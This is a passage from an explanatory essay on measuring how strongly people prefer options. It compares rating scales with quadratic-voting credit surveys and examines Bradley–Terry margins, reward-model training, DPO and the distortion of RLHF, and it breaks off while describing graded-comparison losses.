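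The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang worked out in 2019 how serious this problem is for research on happiness, where people pick answers such as "very happy" or "not too happy". Each answer covers a range of feelings, and we can't tell where in that range anyone falls. We can be sure that group A has a higher average than group B only if A would still be ahead with everyone in A at the bottom of the range for their answer and everyone in B at the top. Because the lowest answer has no lower limit and the highest has no upper limit, this requires that nobody in A chose the lowest answer, nobody in B chose the highest, and A is still ahead after all its answers move down a step. Bond and Lang doubted that real data would ever meet these conditions.

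Researchers therefore assume a shape for the hidden feelings, usually a bell curve. Suppose feelings in one city have an average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1, while those in another have a lower average, 0.8, and a standard deviation of 1.5. If every feeling x is replaced by eˣ, and the boundaries between the boxes are changed in the same way, everyone still ticks the same box. But the averages, given by e^(mean + variance ÷ 2), become about 4.5 and 6.9, so the second city is now ahead. We can't infer the size of a gain from choices for the same reason, because u can be replaced with f(u). Bond and Lang used transformations of this kind to reverse nine well-known findings about happiness, including its U-shaped relation with age.

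Defenders of happiness research reply that such transformations imply implausibly lopsided feelings. In the second city, for example, the top tenth of people would have about 59 percent of all the happiness. The objection is fair for happiness, but not for strength of preference on a local issue, where the council should expect lopsided feelings. Ana alone has 10 of the 17 units at stake on her street.

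### People who use the scale differently

Even if the steps on a scale were equal for each person, they might not be equal across people. Suppose Bo avoids the ends of every scale. Researchers could detect this by asking everyone to rate the darkness of the same three shaded circles. If most people answer 2, 4 and 6 and Bo answers 3, 4 and 5, his answers equal 2 plus half the usual answer. His 2 on the night bus then corresponds to a 0 from most people, which is stronger opposition than the scale allows.

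The economist Daniel Benjamin and his co-authors have developed this method using calibration questions, which are meant to have the same objective answer for everyone. Among about 3,350 online workers, they found large differences in scale use that varied with demographic characteristics. Adjusting for these differences changed some standard findings about wellbeing but not others.

The method assumes that Bo uses the scale the same way for buses as for circles. It also can't undo the ceiling, because stretching Ana's 7 doesn't show whether she gains 3 or 100. And a correction that only shifts and stretches answers assumes that the steps on the scale are equal, so Bond and Lang's objection still applies. Dividing each person's answers by their own standard deviation, as Whitfill and Slocum propose for AI raters, doesn't require circles, but it erases real differences between someone who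 cares a great deal about every issue and someone who cares about none.

### Party loyalty and the top box

Extreme answers cost a respondent nothing. On a score ballot, Bo would exaggerate to win. A survey has no winner, but he may still want to sound like a loyal member of his party. Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2022), in *Who Cares?*, a working paper, model such a person's answer on a scale from −1 to +1 as

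answer = (1 − z) × sincere answer + z × party position,

where z is the weight on loyalty. Take two Democrats whose party position on gun control is +1. One sincerely feels +0.2 and the other +0.9. If z is 0.8, they answer +0.84 and +0.98, and on a 7-point scale both tick the top box.

In their model, a budget helps to separate such people. Each issue has a weight w, which is how much it bothers a respondent to depart from the answer she would like to give. When her credits run short, quadratic prices lead her to multiply each answer by w ÷ (w + k), where k is the same for all her issues and rises as the budget tightens. Suppose she would give the top answer on two issues, with w equal to 3 on one and 1 on the other. If k is 1, her answers shrink to 0.75 and 0.5 of the top answer, so her votes differ on two issues that she would rate the same on a rating scale.

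This works only if w is higher on issues she cares more about. Cavaillé and her colleagues expect that it is, but they concede that someone may care a great deal about an issue, yet find the question badly worded and not mind answering it inaccurately. The proof that votes in an election are proportional to gains doesn't carry over either, because a survey doesn't decide an outcome.

### Ratings and credits side by side

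Quarfoot and colleagues compared rating scales with budgeted votes in February 2016, using registered American voters from a market-research panel. They randomly assigned participants to rate ten policy proposals on a 7-point scale (1,095 people), spend 100 credits on the same proposals at quadratic prices (1,048), or do both, ratings first (1,055). The proposals included a near-total ban on abortion, background checks for gun buyers and equal pay for women.

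On the rating scale, 42 percent of all answers were in the two outermost boxes. With credits, 41 percent of answers were three or more votes for or against, but these were spread from three to ten votes. One participant rated nearly every proposal as strongly as possible, then put most of her credits on guns, Obamacare, abortion and the fight against ISIS. People with credits took longer, 132 seconds compared with 102 on the rating scale, and revised their answers about five times rather than once.

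Answers on most proposals were also closer to a bell curve with credits than with ratings, and Quarfoot and colleagues present this moderation as an advantage. But much of it comes from the limited budget. A budget of 100 credits is enough for three votes on every proposal, or four votes on only six, so even respondents who chose at random would avoid the extremes. The budget may also add false answers. Fewer people than expected cast zero votes on a proposal, possibly because some spent leftover credits on issues they felt neutral about.

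To check the answers, Quarfoot and colleagues asked participants to tick the issues on which they wanted more information about how to take action. People ticked 42.3 percent of the proposals they had rated "very strongly in favor" and 42.8 percent of those for which they had cast three or more votes, so the two methods did about equally well. But the votes also showed differences within the second group, where people who cast three votes for a proposal ticked it less often than people who cast four, five or more.

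So the votes contain some information that the top box doesn't. But ticking a box to ask for more information commits a respondent to no more than ticking "very strongly in favor" does, and it's weak evidence of readiness to act. The experiment also can't show whether the votes did better because of the budget or because a scale with 21 levels has more room at the top than one with seven.

### Checking answers against donations

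*I Can Show What I Really Like* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2021) tested how well ratings and votes bought with credits matched the way people would donate money. In two randomised experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, participants judged either which causes the government should spend more on or aspects of watching a video. According to a summary by the Crowd Dynamics Lab, the group behind the study, every participant then had a chance to win $35 and stated how much of it they would give to each option, such as a charity working on one of the causes. Votes matched the donations significantly better than ratings did when the credit budget was medium or large.

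Donations are a better check than ticks because participants can't keep the money they give away. But dividing $35 among charities is very similar to dividing credits among causes. In both tasks, giving more to one option leaves less for the others, a limit that rating scales don't have. Some of the match may therefore come from their shared format rather than from better information about how much people care.

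### Donations, letters and a change of verdict

In *Who cares?* (2024), Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten tested three survey formats on 3,551 Americans from a panel designed to represent the population. One group rated ten policies by choosing "favor", "oppose" or neither, and then whether they felt that way "a great deal", "moderately" or "a little". Another group answered the same questions and also rated how important each issue was to them personally, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). The last group had 100 credits to spend on votes at quadratic prices.

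The researchers then gave participants ways to act on their opinions. In October 2018, each participant entered a $100 lottery and could promise part of the prize to one of four advocacy groups, which supported or opposed gun control or immigration. Four months later, 1,569 of them returned for two more tasks. They decided how much lottery money to share with a political independent, and could change the amount after learning that this person favoured immigration and opposed gun control. They could also write to their senators about bills on abortion and the minimum wage, and the researchers counted the characters they wrote.

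To compare the formats, the researchers rescaled all answers to run from 0 to 1 and estimated how much behaviour changed between the two ends, in standard deviations. The table gives the gaps between formats, with standard errors in parentheses. A gap smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

| Behaviour | Credits minus ratings | Ratings with importance minus ratings | Credits minus ratings with importance |
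|---|---|---|---|
| Donation on guns | 0.59 (0.14) | 0.20 (0.10) | 0.38 (0.14) |
| Donation on immigration | 0.37 (0.13) | 0.19 (0.10) | 0.17 (0.14) |
| Letter on the minimum wage | 0.03 (0.24) | 0.08 (0.19) | 0.05 (0.28) |
| Letter on abortion | 0.68 (0.21) | 0.38 (0.17) | 0.36 (0.22) |
| Dollars taken back from the independent | 0.46 (0.34) | 0.39 (0.33) | −0.06 (0.35) |
| Share of gift taken back | 0.98 (0.37) | 0.38 (0.33) | 0.49 (0.37) |

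Credits clearly beat plain ratings on four of the six behaviours, but clearly beat ratings with an importance question on only one, the donation on guns.

The 2022 working paper, which analyses the same experiment, concludes that the importance question adds little to an ordinary rating, while the published article concludes that it helps, though less consistently than credits. The conclusions differ mostly because the researchers combined the answers differently. In the working paper they multiplied the importance score by +1 for "favor" or −1 for "oppose", which lost the distinction between "a great deal", "moderately" and "a little". In the article they multiplied the importance score by the full rating, from −3 to +3.

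Suppose Ana favours the bus a great deal and considers it extremely important, Ed favours it a little, and Bo, Cy and Di oppose it moderately. The other four consider it "not too important", which scores 2.

| Resident | Rating only | Working paper's score | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +3 | +5 | +15 |
| Bo, Cy and Di (each) | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Ed | +1 | +2 | +2 |
| Total | −2 | +1 | +5 |

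The bus fails on the ratings alone and barely passes on the working paper's score, while the published score happens to match the true total. Multiplying is still only a convention, and Ana would score 15 whether she gained 10 or 100.

The paper's conclusion changed more between versions than its numbers did. The importance question's advantage over plain ratings doubled from 0.10 to 0.20 on the gun donation but stayed at 0.19 on immigration. In both versions, the main analysis showed no distinguishable difference between ratings with importance and plain ratings on any of the six behaviours. The choice between an importance question and a budget is therefore closer than the working paper suggests.

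The size of the advantage for credits also depends on how the researchers scored the answers. They put ratings and votes on a scale from 0 to 1, with neutral at 0.5, and set 1 at seven votes because few people cast more. Suppose neutral people give nothing and strong supporters all give $30. If the supporters all tick the top box on the rating scale, they score 1, and the estimated change in giving from one end of the scale to the other is $60. If they all cast three votes, they score 0.71, and the same $30 implies a change of $140. The estimate more than doubles, although the votes contain no extra information.

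This can't fully explain the gaps in the table, because in the gun experiment people who cast more votes generally did donate more. But it means the gaps probably overstate how much better credits are at sorting people. Comparing the correlations between each format's answers and behaviour would be a fairer test, because stretching a scale doesn't change a correlation.

Respondents who used credits had to watch a 90-second video about the rules, and the researchers lost 10 percent of the data in that group, compared with 4 percent in the others. Answering with credits took about as long as answering with ratings plus importance.

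Many researchers see opponents of gun control as an intense minority who care more about the issue than supporters do, but in the working paper 43 percent of supporters cast three or more votes on it, compared with 13 percent of opponents. These votes don't directly compare how much the two groups care, because everyone divides the same number of credits among the same ten issues. Opponents may have found more on the list to spend their credits on, such as the border wall or the spending cap. Cavaillé and her colleagues acknowledge that a different list would have changed the votes.

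### A pilot in Brisbane

In *Does Quadratic Voting for Survey Research Improve Policy-Making and Decision Outcomes?*, Bassetti, Chen and Dias tested whether politicians act on better data about the strength of preferences. Citizens in the Gabba Ward of Brisbane, Australia, answered questions on local policy through an online portal, using either ratings or credits. The researchers sent councillors a summary of either the ratings or the credit data, then compared that summary with how the councillors voted. Councillors who received the credit data saw a chart with a bubble for each citizen, and larger bubbles showed stronger preferences.

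Councillors' votes followed citizens' preferences about equally closely in both groups. The slopes were about 0.71 with ratings and 0.74 with credits, each significant only at the 10 percent level. Bassetti and colleagues call this encouraging evidence that credits can be used without harming decisions, but a sample this small could easily miss a harm or a benefit. Their check that the two groups were similar covers only 25 observations, and they expected more than 500 citizens to take part but don't report how many did. They also describe the random assignment as by citizen in one place and by suburb in another. If whole suburbs got the same format, there were even fewer independent comparisons.

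The data may have had little to change in any case. Bassetti and colleagues note that councillors may distrust outside surveys or vote as their party tells them. The pilot shows that a council can run such a survey, but not whether councillors respond to strength of preference.

### Is it the budget or the quadratic price?

Credits differ from ratings in two ways: the limited budget and the rising price of extra votes. The Crowd Dynamics Lab tested these separately in a third experiment, whose results it calls preliminary. Neither a budget with a constant price per vote nor a quadratic price without a budget differed significantly from a rating scale. The lab concludes that both the budget and the rising price are necessary.

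The second result occurs because prices don't matter if credits never run out, so a respondent can give the same extreme answers as on a rating scale. The working paper's model also predicts this, because without a budget k is zero and nothing shrinks.

The result for constant prices is more surprising. In the same model, a budget with a constant price lowers each answer by k ÷ 2w. For the respondent with top answers on two issues, where w is 3 and 1 and k is 1, the answers become 0.83 and 0.5. These are still in the right order and further apart than with quadratic prices, so the budget alone should reveal much of the difference in how strongly the respondent feels about the two issues. But real respondents may behave differently. Quarfoot and colleagues cite research in which people with a constant price put their votes on just one or two issues, which would hide how much they care about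 the rest. Or the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference. The lab's summary gives neither the number of participants nor the effect sizes.

Cavaillé and her colleagues treat the question as open, and have published a web tool that lets other researchers test it by changing the price and the budget. The size of the budget probably matters too. If it is too small, respondents may cut votes almost at random to stay within it, and if it is too large, the rating scale's problems return.

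### What donations can't measure

All these comparisons assume that behaviour shows how much people care. This is nearly true by definition for Cavaillé and her colleagues, who define strength of preference by how likely someone is to take costly action. But it isn't true by definition for a council that wants to know who gains and loses the most wellbeing. If residents donated as much as they were willing to pay to campaigns for and against the night bus, Ana and Bo would each give $20. A survey format that predicted donations perfectly would give them equal scores for strength, although Ana has far more at stake.

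Letters have a similar problem. They take time and confidence in writing, and a long letter may come from someone who enjoys arguing about politics. Donations also depend on whether a person trusts the advocacy group. In the gun and immigration experiment, participants could give to only one group, even if they cared about both issues. The stakes were also low, since each person had roughly a 1 in 100 chance of winning the $100. The researchers discovered that rules on tax-exempt research funds forbade paying out the donations, so the winners kept the full amount. Participants learned this only afterwards, so it couldn't have affected their choices.

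The working paper also compares people's answers with whether a policy would affect them personally, a check that doesn't depend on anyone's money or time. Most men and women gave equal pay the strongest rating, but the share of women rose steadily with the number of votes cast in favour. In seven of eight such comparisons, including gun ownership and plans to have children, votes were more closely related to personal stakes than ratings were. The exception was the border wall, where having immigrant parents made little difference in any format.

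This is closer to what the council wants to know, since Ana's stake in the bus comes from needing it to get home. But the comparison scores votes on the same stretched scale, so it probably exaggerates their advantage too. The comparison also counts strong feelings on behalf of other people as errors. A man who spends half his credits on equal pay because of how his daughter's employer treats her would make the format look worse, even if he reported accurately how much he cares.

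## Binary comparisons and the Bradley–Terry margin

In a binary comparison, the council asks each resident only whether she prefers the night bus or no bus. Ana's answer looks the same as Ed's. But repeated answers can still show how strong a preference is if people don't always answer the same way. Someone who would gain a lot from the bus will nearly always choose it, while someone who hardly cares may choose it one day and not the next. Developers who train AI models on human judgments use a formula that turns these frequencies into scores.

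### From win rates to scores

The psychologist Louis Thurstone developed this idea in 1927. He supposed that a person's impression of the same thing varies from moment to moment, and that she picks whichever of two things makes the stronger impression at that moment. The further apart the two things are, the less often this variation changes her choice. In a widely used version of his model, the difference between two impressions follows a bell curve. In 1952, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a version with a similar curve, the logistic. According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023), Ernst Zermelo had already described their model in 1928, and they rediscovered it independently. The two curves give nearly identical estimates, and the logistic is easier to compute, according to *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021).

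The Bradley–Terry model gives each item a score s. The probability that someone chooses A over B is

p = σ(s_A − s_B), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)).

The gap s_A − s_B is the Bradley–Terry margin. Solving for it gives

margin = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)),

which is the logarithm of the odds that A wins.

| How often A wins | Odds | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
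| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |

Margins add. If A beats B 75 percent of the time and B beats C 75 percent of the time, the margin between A and C is 1.10 + 1.10 = 2.20, so A should beat C 90 percent of the time. A developer can therefore rank items that nobody has compared directly. Only the differences between scores matter, because adding 5 to every score leaves every probability the same.

### How developers train on comparisons

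To train a reward model, a developer shows it a prompt with two answers, one of which a rater chose over the other. Training adjusts the model's scores r to reduce

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If both answers get the same score, the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores 2.20 higher, the loss falls to 0.11, and if it scores 2.20 lower, the loss rises to 2.30. When nine of ten raters choose A over B, the average loss is lowest with A scoring 2.20 higher, which is the margin for a 90 percent win rate. A larger margin would raise the loss for the tenth rater by more than it would lower the combined loss for the other nine.

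Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond the Binary* that developers conventionally collect one judgment per pair. With only one judgment, the loss on that pair keeps falling as the margin grows, so the pair alone can't determine its margin. Other pairs limit the margin because the reward model uses the same parameters for all of them. If raters disagreed about similar answers in other pairs, a huge margin on this pair would raise the loss on those. Most of what a reward model learns about the margin on one pair therefore comes from pairs that resemble it. Some developers do ask raters how much better an answer is, but Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF that almost everyone reduces these ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

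Padmakumar and colleagues tested how well these borrowed margins match a population's preferences. They asked three annotators to estimate how many people out of ten would prefer each answer in 150 pairs, then compared the estimates with a popular reward model's predictions. The correlation was 0.80 on prompts with one correct answer and 0.57 on prompts with several. The test is rough because the annotators were guessing what other people would choose. Even a reward model that matched the estimates perfectly would predict only how many people prefer an answer, not how strongly they prefer it.

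Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and applies the same loss to the language model itself. To replace the score gap, it takes the log of the ratio between the model's probability of writing the chosen answer and its probability of writing the rejected one, subtracts the value of that log ratio at the start of training, and multiplies the result by a constant.

A margin in DPO therefore measures a change from the starting model. Suppose this model writes the rejected answer 20 times as often as the chosen one, and raters prefer the chosen answer 88 percent of the time, a margin of about 2. If the constant is 1, training to match that margin multiplies the odds of the chosen answer by e², or about 7.4, so the model still writes the rejected answer about 2.7 times as often. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that DPO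 and RLHF pursue different objectives in such cases. By their formula, however, the best model under RLHF would also favor the rejected answer here, because RLHF penalizes moving far from the starting model.

### Strength in units of noise

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) object in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* that pairwise comparisons don't show how strong a preference is. That is true of a single comparison, but repeated comparisons contain some information about strength, mixed with something else.

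Whitfill and Slocum compare two pairs of answers. In the first pair, the answers are identical except that one has an obvious spelling mistake. In the second, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Raters would choose the better answer nearly every time in both pairs. If they do so 99 percent of the time, both margins are 4.60, although the medical error matters far more.

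The usual way to make sense of this is to treat each impression as a true value plus random noise. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) writes the model in this form. The noise scale measures how large the random part is, and

margin = (value of A − value of B) ÷ noise scale.

Economists and computer scientists often write β for 1 divided by the noise scale, so the margin is β times the gap in value. The margin measures strength of preference in units of noise. Doubling both the gap and the noise scale leaves every probability unchanged, so comparisons alone can't determine the two separately.

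Suppose that avoiding the spelling mistake is worth 1 unit and avoiding the medical error is worth 100. Both margins are 4.60 if the noise scale is about 0.22 for the spelling pair and 22 for the medical pair. Such a difference in noise is plausible, since anyone can spot a spelling mistake but a layperson may hesitate over medical advice. If the noise scale were 22 for both pairs, raters would choose the answer without the spelling mistake 51 percent of the time.

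We can read margins as strengths of preference only if we assume that the noise scale is the same for every pair. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) examines what happens when raters pay more attention to some pairs than to others. If attention is equal, the fitted scores are the true values times a constant, but if it is unequal, there are usually no scores that fit all the choices. Suppose answers A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0, and each margin is the difference in value times the raters' attention, β. If β is 1 for A against B and for B against C, but 0.5 for A against C, all three margins are 1. No scores give these margins, because if A is 1 above B and B is 1 above C, A must be 2 above C.

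A developer can check whether the margins add up across comparisons, but consistent margins don't prove that the scores measure value. Suppose raters favor answers in a familiar format by 2 units of margin, and an answer in an unfamiliar format is better by 1 unit. The familiar answer then has a margin of 1 and wins 73 percent of the time. If this bias is the same in every comparison, all the margins add up and the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly, even though its scores rank the worse answer first.

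The check also fails for answers to different prompts. Raters compare two replies to a spelling question, or two replies to a medical question, but never a reply to one with a reply to the other. No chain of comparisons links the two prompts, so each can have its own noise scale without causing a contradiction.

People's preferences may violate the model in other ways. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A if a different feature stands out in each comparison. Lambert notes that preferences shift during labeling and depend on how a question is framed.

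### Adding a price

Economists use the same formula, which they call a logit model, to study choices between products. They have a way to remove the noise scale, which is to vary the price. Suppose a researcher asks Ana many times whether she would want the night bus if it cost her m dollars, with a different m each time. She gains 10 units from the bus and loses 0.5 units per dollar, so the log-odds that she says yes are

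β × (10 − 0.5m) = 10β − 0.5β × m.

The table shows how often she says yes with two values of β.

| Price | β = 0.2 | β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 88% | 98% |
| $10 | 73% | 88% |
| $20 | 50% | 50% |
| $30 | 27% | 12% |

If β is 0.2, the researcher finds that the log-odds of a yes are 2 at a price of zero and fall by 0.1 for every dollar. If β is 0.4, they are 4 at a price of zero and fall by 0.2 for every dollar. Dividing the first number by the second gives $20 in both cases, because β multiplies both numbers and cancels. This is Ana's willingness to pay, the price at which she is equally likely to say yes or no. In general, with a gain g and wellbeing per dollar λ, the ratio is βg ÷ βλ = g ÷ λ.

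The method needs β to stay the same as the price changes, but β can differ between issues. If Ana answers carelessly about the bus and carefully about the library, the researcher can still compare her two dollar amounts. The price makes money the unit instead of noise, but a dollar is not worth the same to everyone, so dollar amounts are better for comparing how much one person cares about different things than for comparing people. They also suit a developer who has to compare improvements on different prompts, and Whitfill and Slocum have collected such amounts from raters.

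### Pooling the residents' answers

Most comparison data come from many people who each answer only a few questions. Suppose a city has the same mix of residents as the street, and the council asks each of them once whether they want the bus. Each person chooses the bus with probability σ(β × gain). The council fits one margin to the pooled answers.

| | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
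| People like Ana choose the bus | 52.5% | 73.1% | 99.995% | 100% |
| People like Bo, Cy and Di | 49.5% | 45.0% | 11.9% | 0% |
| People like Ed | 50.2% | 52.5% | 73.1% | 99.995% |
| Pooled share for the bus | 50.2% | 52.1% | 41.8% | 40.0% |
| Pooled margin | 0.01 | 0.09 | −0.33 | −0.41 |
| Margin ÷ β | 1.00 | 0.85 | −0.33 | −0.04 |

The true average gain is 5 ÷ 5 = 1. Dividing the pooled margin by β nearly recovers this number when choices are very noisy. The bus loses once β exceeds about 0.41, and when β is 10, its share is almost exactly the two-fifths of residents who prefer it, as in a majority vote.

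This happens because the logistic curve is nearly straight in the middle and flat at the ends. For small z, σ(z) is about ½ + z ÷ 4, so each person's chance of choosing the bus differs from one half roughly in proportion to her gain, and averaging the chances averages the gains. At a β of 1, Ana is already on the flat part, where her near-certain choice hides differences in strength, as the top box on a rating scale does. If her gain fell from 10 to 5, the residents' gains and losses would cancel out, but the pooled share would drop by only 0.13 percentage points.

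Noise therefore carries information about strength only if it overturns weak preferences more often than strong ones. Random carelessness doesn't help. If β were 1 and half of all answers were coin flips, the bus's share would rise from 42 to 46 percent and it would still lose. Noisier answers also require more data. To distinguish the bus's share from 50 percent by two standard errors, the council would need about 2,200 answers at a β of 0.1 and about 160,000 at 0.01.

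The council could instead ask each resident the same question many times, estimate each person's margin, and average the margins. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study how many repeats this takes to rank AI models by average utility. The obvious method is to estimate each user's margin and cap it at the largest possible value. But if someone's true margin is at the cap, the estimate can only be too low, and this error shrinks slowly with more repeats. Halving the difference in average utility that researchers want to detect can then quadruple the number of repeats needed.

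Aiyer and Shao give better methods, which need only a fixed number of extra repeats to halve the difference. They also prove that no method can do fundamentally better. One of their methods replaces ln(wins ÷ losses) with H(wins) − H(losses), where H(k) = 1 + ½ + … + 1/k. If Ana chooses the bus ten times out of ten, the usual formula gives infinity, but this one gives 2.93. Another method varies the number of repeats at random and needs only a few per person on average.

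The required number of repeats still depends on β. If β is 1, the harmonic method gives the bus a positive average only after about 84 repeats per resident, because each extra yes from Ana adds less to her estimate than the one before. The model also assumes that repeated answers are independent, but real people would probably remember their earlier answers and repeat them, and the extra answers would then add nothing.

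Existing datasets contain few votes from each user. Aiyer and Shao report that a January 2024 dataset from LM Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous chatbots, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Asking users to rank three or more answers might help. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that when raters differ, choices between two answers can't show how preferences vary among them, and that researchers need rankings of at least three.

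### How much average utility training can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage that pooling can do. In their model, each user's utility for an answer lies between 0 and 1, and each user chooses between answers according to her own Bradley–Terry model, with the same β for everyone. The distortion of a training method is

best average utility any model could achieve ÷ average utility of the trained model,

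in the worst case over all possible populations and with unlimited data. A distortion of 2 means that users may get only half the average utility they could have had.

No method that sees one comparison per user can guarantee a distortion below

(β ÷ 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) ÷ (1 − e^(−β)).

To prove this, Gölz and colleagues imagine a small minority who value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. Everyone else values the special answer at 0 and the others at some tiny amount. Suppose β is 4.60, so a user picks a worthless answer over a perfect one 1 percent of the time. If the tiny amount is 0.01 and the minority is 2.3 percent of users, every pair of answers splits the comparisons evenly. No method can then tell which answer is special, although its average utility is 0.0229 and that of each other answer is 0.0098. With many answers, a method will almost certainly pick an ordinary one,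 when the special answer would have given users 2.34 times as much utility on average.

The next table gives the bounds when β is 4.60. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats in more than half of comparisons.

| Method | If the trained model can give any answer | If it must stay close to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Any method with one comparison per user | at least 2.34 | at least 2.34 |
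| Nash learning | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| RLHF and DPO | more than 2.34, at most 5.50 | grows exponentially with β, and has no limit for some ways of choosing pairs |

RLHF does worse because, when nothing limits how far the model can move, it chooses the answer that wins the largest share of its comparisons. Voting theorists call this the Borda rule. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) notes that even infinitely many comparisons would not make the fitted scores follow average utility.

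We can apply this to the night-bus street by setting each resident's less preferred option at 0 and dividing the gains by 10. Ana gets 1 from the bus and Ed gets 0.1, while Bo, Cy and Di each get 0.2 from having no bus. If β is 4.60 on this scale, the bus wins 49.2 percent of comparisons, so both RLHF and Nash learning choose no bus. The residents get an average of 0.12 instead of the 0.22 they would get from the bus, a ratio of 1.83. Ana corresponds to the minority in the proof, since her certainty puts her on the flat part of the curve.

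The ratio depends on where the utility scale starts. Adding 1 to everyone's utility for every option would leave all choices the same but lower the ratio from 1.83 to 1.22 ÷ 1.12, or about 1.09. Distortion is therefore useful for comparing training methods on the same assumptions, but 2.34 is not an estimate of how much real users lose.

RLHF can do much worse when the model must stay close to its starting point. Suppose there are three answers and β is still 4.60. For 95 percent of users, A has a utility of 0.2, B has 0 and C has 1. The remaining 5 percent value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. The average utility of A is 0.19, nearly four times B's 0.05, and A beats B in 68 percent of direct comparisons. But suppose C appears in the comparisons 100 times as often as A or B. The scores of A and B then depend mostly on how they do against C, and B beats C slightly more often (5.9 percent) than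 A does (4.8 percent), so B gets the higher score. If the starting model almost never writes C, training can do little except make A or B more likely, and it makes B more likely.

The problem here is that most of the comparisons include an answer that the model hardly ever writes. If the comparisons matched the model's own output, almost all of them would be between A and B, and A would score higher. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do in that case. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a response that Haghtalab co-wrote, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues focus on this mismatch and analyze a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards. They are more favorable to the method, calling it "a decent utilitarian aligner" in their subtitle.

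Gölz and colleagues think their results also apply to LM Arena's leaderboard, which fits a single Bradley–Terry model to everyone's votes. The site compares new and highly ranked models more often than others, and for some uneven choices of pairs, the top-ranked model could be arbitrarily less useful than a rival.

### An impossibility theorem and its assumptions

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always find the best available model from ordinal data, even when the preferences are a single person's. Their theorem applies to RLHF, DPO and methods that weight pairs by a strength estimated from such data.

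The proof needs only two prompts, such as a question about a drug dose and a request for a birthday poem. Suppose Model 1 gives the better answer about the dose and Model 2 writes the better poem. A health company and a greeting-card company each have to choose one of the models. They agree on which response is better for each prompt, but the health company cares more about the dose and the card company more about the poem. Their raters produce identical data, with one win for each model. An algorithm given only these data must pick the same model for both companies, so it picks the wrong one for one of them.

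The theorem matters only if no available model does well on both prompts. Whitfill and Slocum offer some evidence that training involves such trade-offs. They tracked 100 test pairs during a DPO run and found that the loss on 27 of them ended up higher than at the start, although the average loss fell. This does not show that a better algorithm would have had to raise the loss on any pairs, or that the loss rose on the wrong ones.

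The proof also assumes that raters always choose the better answer. Suppose instead that their choices are noisy, with the same noise scale on both prompts. The health company's raters might choose the better dose answer 99 percent of the time and the better poem 62 percent, and the percentages might be reversed for the card company's raters. The two companies' data would then differ, and with enough repeated comparisons an algorithm could infer which prompt mattered more to each company. Gölz and colleagues note that if we could observe many comparisons from one person, the Bradley–Terry model would recover her utilities, apart from an arbitrary starting point, and the distortion would be 1.

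Whitfill and Slocum reply that real datasets usually contain a single comparison for each pair, so nobody can observe these frequencies. Developers could change this by paying for more judgments of each pair. A reward model can also estimate the frequencies from many similar pairs, although this pools the judgments of different raters.

Their spelling example is a stronger reply. If the noise scale can differ between prompts, a 99 percent win rate on the dose and a 62 percent win rate on the poem don't show which improvement matters more. The raters may care a lot about the dose, or they may care little but find the better answer easy to spot. Two companies with opposite priorities could then produce identical win rates even if every comparison were repeated without limit, so the two-prompt proof also holds with win frequencies in place of single wins.

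## Asking raters how much better one answer is

If raters reject both a spelling mistake and dangerous medical advice every time, the two flaws produce the same win rate. A graded comparison, in which the rater also marks on a scale how much better one answer is, can separate the two cases with one judgment per pair. A rater might call the correctly spelled answer "slightly better" and the safe medical answer "significantly better".

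### What the steps mean

Meta collected graded comparisons to train its Llama 2 chat models. *Llama 2* (2023) lists the grades as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better / unsure". Meta's reward model was most accurate on the "significantly better" pairs, and its accuracy fell gradually as the two answers became more alike.

Researchers at NVIDIA gave raters a definition of each step. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, offered three steps in each direction and no tie, hoping that raters would look harder for small differences. The instructions were roughly these:

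- "Slightly better" is for minor differences in clarity or formatting, or for matters of taste.
- "Better" is for a clear difference when the worse answer is still acceptable.
- "Much better" is for a large difference, such as when only one answer is correct or only one follows the instructions.

Raters still agreed only moderately, scoring 0.489 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Three to five people judged most pairs. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgments, averaged them, and dropped pairs where those three were far apart or averaged out to a tie. Agreement rose to 0.878, largely because this procedure removes disagreement. This left 6,766 training pairs.

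The same raters also scored each answer separately for helpfulness on a five-step scale. When two answers got the same helpfulness score, the raters had a consistent preference 45.5 percent of the time, so comparing answers side by side brought out differences that the separate scores did not show.

### Four ways to train on a step

Suppose a rater marks answer A "significantly better" than answer B, and the reward model currently scores A 1 point higher. The binary loss from the previous section is −ln σ(1) = 0.31, however much better the rater marks A. Developers have changed this loss in several ways to take the degree of preference into account.

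Meta's version adds a margin term, a constant m that the developer subtracts from the score gap:

loss = −ln σ(gap − m).

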